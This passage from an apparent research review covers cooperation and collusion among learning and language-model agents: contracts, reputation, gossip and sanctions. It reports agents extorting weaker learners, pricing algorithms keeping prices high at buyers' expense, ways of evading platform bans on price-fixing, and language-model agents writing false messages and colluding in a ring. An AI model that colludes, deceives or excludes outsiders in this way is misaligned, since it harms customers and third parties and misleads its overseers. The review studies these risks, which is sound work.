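Z loses 4 points from the contract between X and Y, so it would veto the contract if it could. However, giving every affected agent a veto would also let an agent block a useful contract until the others paid it off. A right to compensation partly avoids this problem. If X and Y had to pay Z the 4 points it loses, they would have nothing to gain from their contract, but a contract that created more value than it destroyed could still go ahead.

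Either right is less useful when the harm falls on many people. If a hundred customers shared Z's loss, each would lose 0.04 points, and none would object if objecting meant losing 0.1. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a related problem in which firms that automate jobs reduce demand for one another's products. Even if every worker had an AI agent to bargain with their employer, much of the harm would fall outside the firm. Firms could not easily agree to automate less either, because the harm is spread among many of them and none can verify how much its rivals automate. In such cases, outsiders need a representative who can act for all of them.

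### Limits on contracts

A platform could refuse to enforce contracts that set prices or penalise members for dealing with outsiders. X and Y could get around such a ban by agreeing to share their sales revenue equally. Each would still earn 6 if both charged the high price, but only 4 if either charged the low price, so the contract would keep prices high without mentioning them.

The sellers could also avoid contracting with each other. *Game Manipulators* (2023) examines whether outsiders seeking profit would change a game by offering players binding contracts. Here, X and Y could each promise to pay an outside company 5 points if it charged the low price, provided the other seller made the same promise. The high price would again be better for both, and the company could charge each seller up to 2 points for the service. Some agents may not need a contract at all. *Games with Payments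 between Learning Agents* (2024) studies players who let their learning agents pay one another.

Platforms would therefore do better to examine how an arrangement affects third parties than to look for forbidden terms. For X and Y, that means comparing the 8 points Z gets under their contract with the 12 it gets without it. To do this, the platform has to know the outsiders' payoffs and predict how agents will respond. It also has to decide which losses count, since a contract that helps two agents offer a better service may take customers from a rival.

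## What happens when agents learn by reinforcement

Theory can identify behaviour that would last once agents had adopted it, but agents that learn by trial and error may never adopt it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. When several agents learn together and each tries to increase only its own reward, they usually end up defecting. Researchers have used versions of all four mechanisms to change this, and some of the agents they trained formed teams or kept prices high.

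### Why independent learners defect

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents to play a game called Gathering. The agents move around a small grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Either can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting a rival earns no points, but removing it leaves all the apples to the shooter. Each agent used a neural network to estimate how much reward every action would eventually bring, and treated the other agent as part of its surroundings. After 40 million steps, agents seldom fired where apples grew back quickly, but fired often where apples were scarce or removed rivals stayed out longer.

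Most earlier studies had treated cooperation as a single move. In Gathering, cooperation is a way of behaving over a thousand steps, and agents have to learn it while they learn the rest of the game.

The donation game shows why learners drift towards defection. Suppose an agent that helps loses 1 point and its partner gains 3, and both agents start by helping at random half the time. An agent then averages 0.5 points when it helps and 1.5 when it refuses, so it learns to refuse, and so does its partner. Once both refuse, an agent that tries helping loses 1 point and gets nothing back. Two tit-for-tat players would each gain 2 points a round, but these agents don't learn to cooperate because neither has met a partner that rewards help.

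### Learning to anticipate a partner's learning

An agent can do better if it accounts for its partner's learning. Suppose the agent helps with probability p after its partner has helped and with probability q after its partner has refused. Each time the partner helps, it gives up c and raises its chance of getting b in the next round by p − q. In a long game, the partner learns to help if b(p − q) > c, which means p − q > 1/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. An ordinary learner has little reason to widen that gap by helping more often after its partner helps, because the extra help loses points now and benefits it only after the partner has changed.

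Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built this foresight into the learning rule, known as LOLA. Agent 1 adjusts its behaviour to raise

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that determine how the two agents behave, V₁ and V₂ are their expected total rewards, and η is the size of a learning step. An ordinary learner leaves out Δθ₂, the change its partner is about to make to θ₂. That change depends on how agent 1 behaves, so a LOLA agent can influence it.

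Foerster and colleagues tested the rule in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators get −1 each per round and two defectors get −2. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA learners −1.06. The LOLA learners' behaviour matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary learners. In a separate comparison, an agent's average reward depended on both agents' learning rules:

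| | Partner learns in the ordinary way | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learning** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent earned more reward with LOLA whichever learning rule its partner used, so choosing between the two rules is not a social dilemma, even though the game itself is.

LOLA also worked in the Coin Game, where an agent gets 1 point for any coin but its partner loses 2 if the coin was the partner's colour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when LOLA agents had to infer their partner's behaviour from its moves instead of having direct access to its network's parameters. *COLA* (2022) points out that when both agents use LOLA, each wrongly assumes the other is an ordinary learner.

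Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues explained why such foresight can lead to cooperation in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024). Their agents remember many games in a row, so they can observe how a partner changes without access to its network. When trained against ordinary learners, the agents learned to extort them, much as Press and Dyson's strategies do. Extortioners with fixed strategies end up not helping each other at all. But when two of these agents kept learning against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more until both cooperated.

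Learning-aware agents trained only with each other kept defecting, whereas those trained with both learning-aware agents and ordinary learners came to cooperate with each other. They still extorted ordinary learners, although they weren't told which kind of partner they faced. The pattern was similar in a two-player game in which someone has to clean a river before apples will grow. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning fairly evenly among themselves and got ordinary learners to do more of it, though the ordinary learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by other methods.

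These agents formed an in-group based on ability, without a tag or a shared maker. If large companies used more sophisticated agents than their customers did, similar training might produce agents that cooperate with other companies' agents and extract more from customers' agents.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) made this result easier to reproduce by showing that standard reinforcement learning can produce cooperation without a special rule for anticipating a partner's learning. The agents played prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, half of them against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. They had to work out from the moves which kind of partner they had.

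To play well against so many strategies, an agent has to adapt within a single game. Weis and colleagues showed in three steps how this leads to cooperation:

1. They trained an agent against fixed strategies only, and it learned to find the best response to each during the game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent exploited its partner's willingness to adapt and learned to extort it.
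3. They trained two such extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative.

Cooperation collapsed when agents trained only against another learner. It also collapsed when researchers told them at the start who their partner was, because they no longer had to adapt during the game and so their partner's moves could not sway them. Information about partners helps reputation work, but here it undermined cooperation. Weis and colleagues expect the approach to scale because language models already adapt to what they see in a conversation, but their own agents were small networks choosing between two moves.

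### Learning to use reputations

In theory, stern judging, a rule that gives a good reputation to agents who help good partners and refuse to help bad ones, can sustain cooperation when records are public. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) tested whether agents would learn to make use of it. Ten agents met in random pairs, 200 times per episode for 10,000 episodes, and a central authority tracked their reputations with an error rate of one in a thousand. Each agent used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation. Here, the situation was the partner's reputation.

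Most agents learned to ignore reputations and defect. A good reputation helps an agent only if others act on it, and at the beginning nobody does. When recipients gained ten times what helpers gave up, cooperation reached only about 40%. When they gained five times what helpers gave up, stern judging did hardly any better than a norm that gives everyone a bad reputation, although an evolutionary model of a similar population predicts about 70% cooperation.

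Anastassacos and colleagues solved this by adding agents that always helped partners with a good reputation and refused the rest. Cooperation became established once these agents made up 20% of the group. This is close to the theoretical prediction that an agent gains by helping once the share of partners that respond to reputation exceeds c/b, which is 1/5 here.

Another remedy was to add to each agent's reward what its strategy would earn against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to at most 75%. Some agents learned to help partners with the label "good" and others learned to help those with the label "bad", because nothing in the game determines which label deserves help. Both camps reciprocated, but agents from different camps could not cooperate consistently. Combining the two remedies produced at least 90% cooperation when fixed agents made up only 5% of the population.

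Agents found it much harder to learn how to judge each other. When a randomly chosen agent assigned reputations after each meeting, the learners reached only 30% cooperation, even though half the population were fixed reciprocators. Adding the reward for doing well against oneself raised this to 80%. Agents settled on image scoring in about three quarters of cases, although it is fragile in theory.

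More recent work has changed how agents learn. *Bottom-up reputation promotes cooperation with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a 2025 paper, has agents learn to assign reputations without a central norm, and the reputations they assign affect their neighbours' rewards. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) ties how much an agent experiments to reputation, and *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) also uses reputation to modulate learning. These additions may make reputation easier to learn, but the finding that ordinary Q-learners tend to ignore it still stands. A platform could make such additions to its own agents but not to those that other companies train.

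### Selecting rewards by group results

Selection between groups can shape the rewards agents learn from before they start learning. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* by Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), each agent's total reward was the points it earned in the game plus an internal reward, which a small neural network calculated from how well all the players had been doing. Agents learned to earn more total reward from one game to the next, while the networks evolved far more slowly, as the program copied successful ones with small changes.

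Games involved five players from a population of 50. In Cleanup, players had to leave the apple field and clean a river, which earned them nothing, or no apples would grow. In Harvest, apples stopped growing back if players picked too many in one place. The combined score of all five players depended on how the internal reward evolved and who played with whom:

| Internal reward | Players in a game | Cleanup | Harvest |
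|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| Separate for each agent, selected on that agent's score | Random | About 0 | Somewhat higher |
| Separate for each agent, selected on that agent's score | Grouped by how cooperative they had been | High | High |
| Shared by all five, selected on the group's score | Random | High | High |

Selecting internal rewards by individual results mostly produced selfish rewards, as the theory predicts. Selecting them by group results worked better, even though the program still copied the agents' behaviour according to individual scores. Grouping cooperative players together worked about as well, but it requires a reliable measure of how cooperative each agent has been. The shared reward does not need that measure, but every agent has to see how much the others are earning, which competing companies would probably not allow.

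This is a practical way for an operator that controls all its agents to produce teamwork. But the groups in these games never met, so a reward that made agents hostile to outsiders would have scored just as well as one that didn't. The models of parochial altruism suggest that such hostility could affect the score once groups compete directly.

### Learning what to punish

Agents can also learn a rule by watching what others punish. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of a given colour grow faster the more common that colour is, so the group does best by settling on one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, half prefer green, and none prefer blue. Agents can zap each other with a beam, and an agent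 hit twice in quick succession loses 10 points.

Every agent saw all the punishments and learned to predict what the group would punish. Each agent got an extra reward for punishing the same behaviour as the group and a penalty for punishing anything else. Averaged over 20 training runs, the most common colour came to make up more than half of the berries. Agents also earned more than ordinary learners, even after subtracting losses from punishment. They punished about as often as before, so the improvement came from a change in whom they punished.

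Some groups settled on planting blue berries. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punished those who planted nothing, the others learned to approve of planting blue, and the habit reinforced itself. This resembles Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, except that here agents arrived at the unwanted rule by learning.

In a second game, agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did worse than agents that saw every punishment, but better than ordinary learners. The benefits also depended on stopping agents from updating their predictions of what the group would punish. When the updates continued, group earnings rose sharply and then fell, possibly because agents forgot how to recognise an offence once nobody was committing it.

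A rule with no purpose can make useful rules easier to learn. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) placed agents in a world with poisonous berries that harmed them only after a delay. Agents learned to avoid the poison more easily if others punished them for eating it, because the punishment came sooner than the illness. When eating a harmless berry was also taboo, agents learned enforcement and compliance faster and more reliably. The 2022 version, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, reports that the extra taboo raised the group's overall returns. The taboo probably helped by giving agents more practice at enforcing and obeying rules.

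The experiment shows that a group can do better while enforcing a pointless rule, so rising earnings are poor evidence that all of a group's rules are useful. It does not show that agents invent such rules, because the researchers wrote both taboos.

Punishments may also need to change with circumstances. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) studies how incentives can keep agents cooperating when the rewards in their environment change.

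### Teams that leave someone out

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents that formed teams without instructions about whom to side with. In each training game, agents belonged to random groups whose members shared some of their rewards. Agents had only rough information about who shared with whom, and some knew more than others, so they had to judge from behaviour who was on their side. Baker then tested them in games where every agent kept all of its reward.

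In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners always defected. Agents with the new training cooperated with each other and defected more often against a partner that always defected. In a three-player version, they also tended to treat a new partner based on how it had treated others, though less reliably.

In Prisoner's Buddy, a game used to test whether agents would form teams, five agents each choose another agent or sit out. If two agents choose each other, each gets 2 points. If an agent's choice is not returned, it loses 2 points and the agent it chose gains 1. Ordinary learners formed no teams and earned nothing. Baker's agents formed pairs that often lasted nearly the whole game. With five players, at least one is always left without a partner.

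Being left out had worse consequences in Oasis, a simulated physical world with enough food for only two of its three agents. Agents can attack each other, and they earn a point for each step they survive, lose many points when they die, and return after 100 steps. Deaths were spread fairly evenly among ordinary learners. Among Baker's agents, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game, because the other two had teamed up and mostly kept it away from the food. They died less often and earned more on average than ordinary learners.

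Baker wanted agents to form teams, so these coalitions were intended. But although the training rewarded sharing and never hostility, two agents learned to shut out a third when food was scarce. Average reward rose as this happened, so an operator who monitored only the average would have seen an improvement.

In a simple version of a game from *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, three players each have one chip, which they must give away or discard. Whoever ends up with the most chips wins 1 point, and players who tie share it. If player C discards its chip, the payoffs to A and B are:

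| | B gives its chip to A | B discards its chip |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives its chip to B** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
| **A discards its chip** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

If A and B exchange chips, each gets 1/2 instead of 1/3, and C gets nothing. But each does better by keeping the other's gift and discarding its own chip, so the alliance is a prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary learners failed to form alliances, while learners that could make binding contracts succeeded. The tendency to defect that prevents useful cooperation had also protected C, and contracts removed that protection.

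### Pricing algorithms

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether sellers' algorithms would learn to keep prices high without communicating. Two Q-learning algorithms repeatedly chose from 15 prices. Each could see only the prices from the previous round, and each gave profit one round later a weight of 0.95, well above the 1/2 that two sellers need in the simple cartel model. The researchers measured collusion by the profit gain:

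(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The sellers' profit gain is 0 if they compete fully and 1 if they act as a single monopolist. It mostly ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. In the main example, it averaged about 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

High prices alone could mean that the algorithms had failed to learn to compete. To check, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually raised their prices to near the original level over a few rounds. The punishment usually made the first cut unprofitable. The algorithms had therefore learned a form of reciprocity at customers' expense, although nobody had programmed them to punish and they had no way to make an agreement.

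Economists disagree about how far this result applies to real markets. The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and at one price change a minute, 525,600 rounds take a year. A company could train its algorithm in a simulation first, but the algorithm would then face rivals it had not trained against. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn paired algorithms that had trained separately, and collusion consistently broke down. They found that collusion could survive if the algorithms had fewer strategies to choose from, because this made each algorithm less closely fitted to one rival.

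The design of the algorithm also affects prices. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices fell close to the competitive level when algorithms also worked out what they would have earned at prices they had not charged. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued that apparent collusion can result from too little experimentation, which leaves algorithms stuck at high prices. Better algorithms might therefore collude less, at least in some markets.

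*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025) proves that sellers can reach high prices without punishing price cuts. Suppose one seller uses an algorithm from a broad class that learns to do at least as well as any single fixed price would have done. If a second seller chooses its prices to maximise profit against that algorithm, prices end up near the monopoly level. Neither seller threatens the other, and both are just trying to earn more. A regulator that looked only for retaliation against price cuts would miss this.

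### What small simulated worlds can and cannot show

Simulations are good at showing what is possible. They have shown that two agents can shut out a third, and that two algorithms can keep prices high, without language or any instruction to do so. Researchers can also test what causes a result by rerunning training with one feature changed, which is rarely possible in a working market. Weis and colleagues did this when they told agents who their partners were.

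The numbers are much less likely to carry over. Meulemans and colleagues trained the same kind of network with an older learning-aware method, and the whole group defected. Even the direction of an effect can depend on the game. Leibo and colleagues found that larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where aiming the beam takes skill, but more cooperative in a hunting game, where cooperating was the harder skill. So we can't infer from these experiments whether more capable agents will cooperate more in general.

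Nearly all of these agents also began by acting at random and learned only from playing their game. Language-model agents were trained on text about tit-for-tat, reputations and cartels, so they may not have to discover reciprocity by chance. Their training may also give them habits that no agent in Gathering could have.

Finally, most of these worlds contain only the agents. Researchers usually count training as a success if the agents' combined reward goes up, which makes sense when everyone affected is a player. By that measure, two sellers' algorithms that learned to charge the monopoly price would get a perfect score, because the measure leaves out the buyers.

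## How language-model agents behave under each mechanism

A language-model agent can play a new game as soon as it has read the rules, so researchers can test the same agents under several mechanisms and compare the results. This is difficult with agents built for a single game.

### Four games

Tewolde and colleagues compared repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts, but not group selection. Two of their games are the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game in which three players each hold one unit. The other two work as follows:

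- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both earn that many points. Otherwise the lower number counts for both, but the player who named it earns 2 more and the other earns 2 less. Each player wants to undercut the other slightly, and the undercutting ends with both at 2.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to entrust money to another, who decides at the same moment whether to share the returns. If the investor entrusts the money, both earn 10 when the partner shares, but the investor gets 0 and the partner 20 when the partner keeps everything. If the investor holds back, the payoffs are 6 and 2 when the partner shares, and 4 each when it does not. The partner always earns more by not sharing, so the investor does better to hold back.

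The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each model was instructed to maximise its own points. Under repetition, agents kept the same partners. Under reputation, they met new partners every round and saw what those partners had done before. A version with deeper records also showed how those partners' earlier partners had behaved, and how the earlier partners' own partners had behaved. Under both repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw only the last three rounds.

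With mediators and contracts, agents played a single round under the proposal that won their vote, which they could still decline to use.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem by Tewolde and colleagues on mediators and contracts also covers repetition and reputation, as long as another round is likely enough. All four mechanisms can therefore sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. The proofs use the same kind of threat as the folk theorem.

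How likely another round has to be depends on the game. Suppose an agent gains g by defecting once and then loses l in every later round. If each further round happens with probability w, it can expect w/(1 − w) later rounds, so cooperating is better if w > g/(g + l). For the agent with the most to gain, this gives:

| Game | Payoff if all cooperate | Payoff if all defect | Gain from defecting once | Loss in each later round | w must exceed |
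|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Public goods | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Trust game | 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0.63 |

At 0.8, another round was likely enough in all four games.

The guarantee is weaker if records show only what a partner did. An agent that punishes a defector then looks like a defector itself, as it does under image scoring, so it may prefer not to punish. Cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium, but it relies on a threat that agents might not want to carry out. The same weaker guarantee applies whenever agents see only a limited number of past rounds, as in these experiments.

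Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, because one agent cannot gain by cooperating or signing a contract alone. The theorem therefore does not show that agents will cooperate.

### Equal guarantees, unequal results

The experiments used every combination of models that could play each game together, three times each. Scores run from 0, the payoff when everyone defects, to 1, the payoff when everyone cooperates. Calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report, the scores are:

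| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, deeper records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
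| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts outperformed mediation almost entirely because of the public goods game. In the other three games, contracts averaged 0.78 and mediation 0.77. Repetition did nearly as well as either in the prisoner's dilemma and better than both in the trust game.

The mechanisms differ in how much an agent has to guess about other agents. Once everyone has signed a well-designed contract, cooperating earns more whatever the others do. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts had this property. Under repetition, an agent has to predict how its partner will respond later, and under reputation it has to predict how strangers will respond. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the models' stated reasons, and it identified uncertainty about other players in the reasons for 58% of decisions under reputation.

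Weaker models also lowered the averages. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, although they could have earned more by delegating. GPT-4o sometimes identified the best move but still chose at random to stay unpredictable. It scored 0.24 under mediation, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored about 0.86.

Average scores also don't show how the points were divided between players. In the trust game, the two players together earn 20 points if the investor entrusts the money, whether or not the partner shares the returns, and 8 if the investor does not. The score of 0.89 for repetition therefore shows that investors usually entrusted the money, but it doesn't show whether their partners shared the returns. Contracts can also lead to unequal payoffs, because they move points between players. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85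 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if nobody had contributed, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.62, but Tewolde and colleagues also remark that Claude could be overly nice under contracts.

### Why reputation did badly

Under reputation, models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. They defected against 80% to 100% of partners that had just defected. The models' stated reasons sometimes included reciprocity under repetition but never under reputation.

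This may partly reflect timing. Partners without a record presumably appear in the first round, so comparing them with partners who have one also compares the first round with later rounds. By the later rounds, agents may have met defectors and become more cautious in general. A few defectors can make agents cautious more easily when everyone keeps changing partners.

Another odd result suggests the same thing. In the prisoner's dilemma with simple records, the score fell from 0.54 to 0.41 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.8 to 0.9. Theory predicts the opposite, since a good reputation is worth more in a longer game. But the scores weight each round by the chance of reaching it, so the first round makes up about 30% of the score at 0.7 and only 10% at 0.9. If cooperation starts fairly high and then declines, the score will be lower at 0.9 even if agents behave the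 same way in both games.

Deeper records lowered the score in all four games, even though they should have helped agents tell justified refusals from unjustified ones. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories badly, and shortening the history from three rounds to two did raise cooperation slightly.

Models can still use reputation in some settings. In the benchmark's stag hunt, two players do best by cooperating as long as each expects the other to cooperate. Players averaged 4.96 out of 5 points under reputation with simple records, compared with 4.79 under repetition, 4.71 under mediation, 4.33 under contracts and 3.67 with no mechanism. This ranking is nearly the reverse of that for social dilemmas. Reputation seems to work better when agents need only reassurance about each other than when they could gain by defecting.

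### When better-scoring models spread

Tewolde and colleagues also used replicator dynamics to simulate what would happen if users kept switching to models that earned more. All six models started with equal shares, and the simulation ran for 1,000 steps:

| Mechanism | Score with equal shares | Score after better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
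| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Defectors displaced the few cooperative agents when there was no mechanism. Under a mechanism, models that cooperated reliably earned more from each other and displaced the rest. Some models had done well only because others were easy to exploit. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from the second-highest earnings to the second-lowest. The simulation left out reputation, under which partners changed every round and no pair of models had a fixed payoff.

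This is selection between models, since each model spread according to its own average earnings. Groups of agents did not compete with one another, so the result does not show whether help that leaves the helper worse off could spread.

The benchmark does not measure harm to outsiders, because everyone affected is a player. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could support collusion. If their results carry over to harmful agreements, contracts between agents from different makers deserve particular attention, since they worked even when the models differed widely in ability. If users chose whichever agent earned most, the agents best at making such agreements would also tend to spread.

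### Gossip

Reputation worked much better in experiments where agents told each other what had happened. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), nine agents played a donation game in which a donor could give up 1 point to give the recipient 5. No pair met twice, so no agent could repay a favour directly. After each decision, the recipient wrote a message about the donor that all agents could read, using one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism.

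The prompts told agents to care only about their own long-term payoff and said that the game would continue indefinitely, although the researchers stopped it after 36 rounds. They also explained how to look for an equilibrium. The table shows how often agents helped, with the last column giving results when agents knew which round would be the last:

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, no advice on equilibria | Gossip, known last round |
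|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 100% | 2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 46% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 69% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not thinking | 0% | 94% | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 58% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 91% | 0% |

Gossip raised cooperation for every model. Removing the advice on equilibria made little difference to the strongest models, but cooperation rose or fell sharply in some others. When agents know which round is last, cooperation should in theory unravel backward from that round. Models that Zhu and colleagues classed as reasoning models behaved this way, but GPT-4o mini kept helping.

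The same contrast appeared when the prompts varied how much agents should value the future. Cooperation can be an equilibrium if the weight on the next round is at least c/b, which is 0.2 here. DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode never helped at a weight of 0.1, helped 80% of the time at 0.5 and always helped at 0.99. GPT-4o mini helped at least 99% of the time at all three weights. A high cooperation rate can therefore come from agents that respond to incentives or from agents that ignore them, and only those that respond are likely to stop helping when it no longer benefits them.

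Several differences probably explain why gossip succeeded where reputation did badly in *CoopEval*. In the gossip experiments, help was worth five times what the helper gave up, compared with twice in *CoopEval*, and agents put more weight on the future. Zhu and colleagues also appear to have run each population on a single model, which makes it easier for agents to share a standard of good behaviour. The gossip messages also contained a judgement as well as a record. When the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless agents were told which number was good, and some models did worse even when told. Agents trained with reinforcement learning had similar trouble agreeing on what a label meant.

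Results also depended on the game. Llama 4 Maverick helped 94% of the time in the donation game but cooperated 17% of the time when five agents played a prisoner's dilemma with gossip.

In a simulated market, six sellers chose whether to make high-quality or low-quality goods, and six buyers posted reviews. With DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11% to 99%. Buyers' average earnings per round rose from 1.06 to 2.93 and sellers' from 1.06 to 1.91. With GPT-4o mini, the share of high-quality goods rose only from 0% to 13%, and overall earnings hardly changed. Unlike most of these experiments, this one has customers as players, so the results include their gains and losses.

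### False messages and a small ring

In the theoretical equilibrium with gossip, recipients tell the truth but gain nothing by it, because donors treat a recipient according to what others have said about it, regardless of what it says itself. A small incentive could therefore be enough to make recipients lie.

Some agents wrote false messages without being told to lie. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. Qwen3-235B accused another donor of defecting, even though it had helped, and advised other agents to withhold their help. Zhu and colleagues still found high cooperation with most models despite occasional false messages. When donors could report on themselves, the stronger reasoning models were mostly honest, while some weaker ones refused to help, claimed that they had helped, and earned less in the long run.

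The researchers also added two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and made false accusations against everyone else. With most models, the other agents compared these messages with their own experience, helped the pair less and earned more than the pair did. But this ring was easy to detect because its members never helped anyone, so every partner had direct evidence against them. A ring that treated most outsiders well and exploited only a few would leave much less evidence.

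### Choosing whether to face sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to repeat the 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach. Seven agents played 15 rounds, each dividing 20 tokens per round. The multiplier of 1.6 and the number of tokens needed to reward or punish were the same as in the original. Agents' labels changed every round, so none could build a lasting reputation.

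| Participants | Average contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final round) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
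| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini with high reasoning come from one simulation each, and the other models' figures from five.

Models without special training in reasoning contributed more, and three of the four nearly always chose sanctions, but they rarely punished anyone. Suppose all seven agents are in the same group. An agent that keeps its 20 tokens instead of contributing them gains 20 − (20 × 1.6)/7 ≈ 15.4 tokens. If each of the other six spent one token on punishment, the free rider would lose 6 × 3 = 18 tokens, which would make free riding unprofitable. To get the same effect by withholding rewards, the group would have to give each contributor at least 16 tokens.

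GPT-4o almost always joined the group with sanctions but never punished anyone, so fear of punishment probably does not explain its contributions. Because agents chose their own group, those already inclined to contribute may have preferred the one with sanctions. o3-mini with medium reasoning always chose the group with sanctions but contributed only about half its tokens. These results do not show that sanctions caused the cooperation, or that a group of generous models could defend itself against a determined free rider.

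### Telling generous partners from exploitative ones

An agent that always cooperates looks good among cooperators, even if anyone could exploit it. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how agents' behaviour changed with their partners' behaviour. It tested small models that anyone can download, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

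In the test of direct reciprocity, agents played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against four fixed strategies, two generous and two extortionate. One measure was an agent's cooperation rate with generous partners minus its rate with extortionate ones. Another was its cooperation rate after both players had cooperated minus its rate after its partner had exploited it. The first measure is zero both for agents that always cooperate and for agents that never cooperate, so it has to be read alongside the overall cooperation rate.

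Reasoning models tended to pursue immediate gains and let cooperation break down. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them, which Jung and colleagues call passive compliance and treat as a weakness. But Press and Dyson's work implies that cooperating earns the highest score against an extortioner with a fixed strategy. Refusing to be exploited helps only if the partner can adapt or if others are watching.

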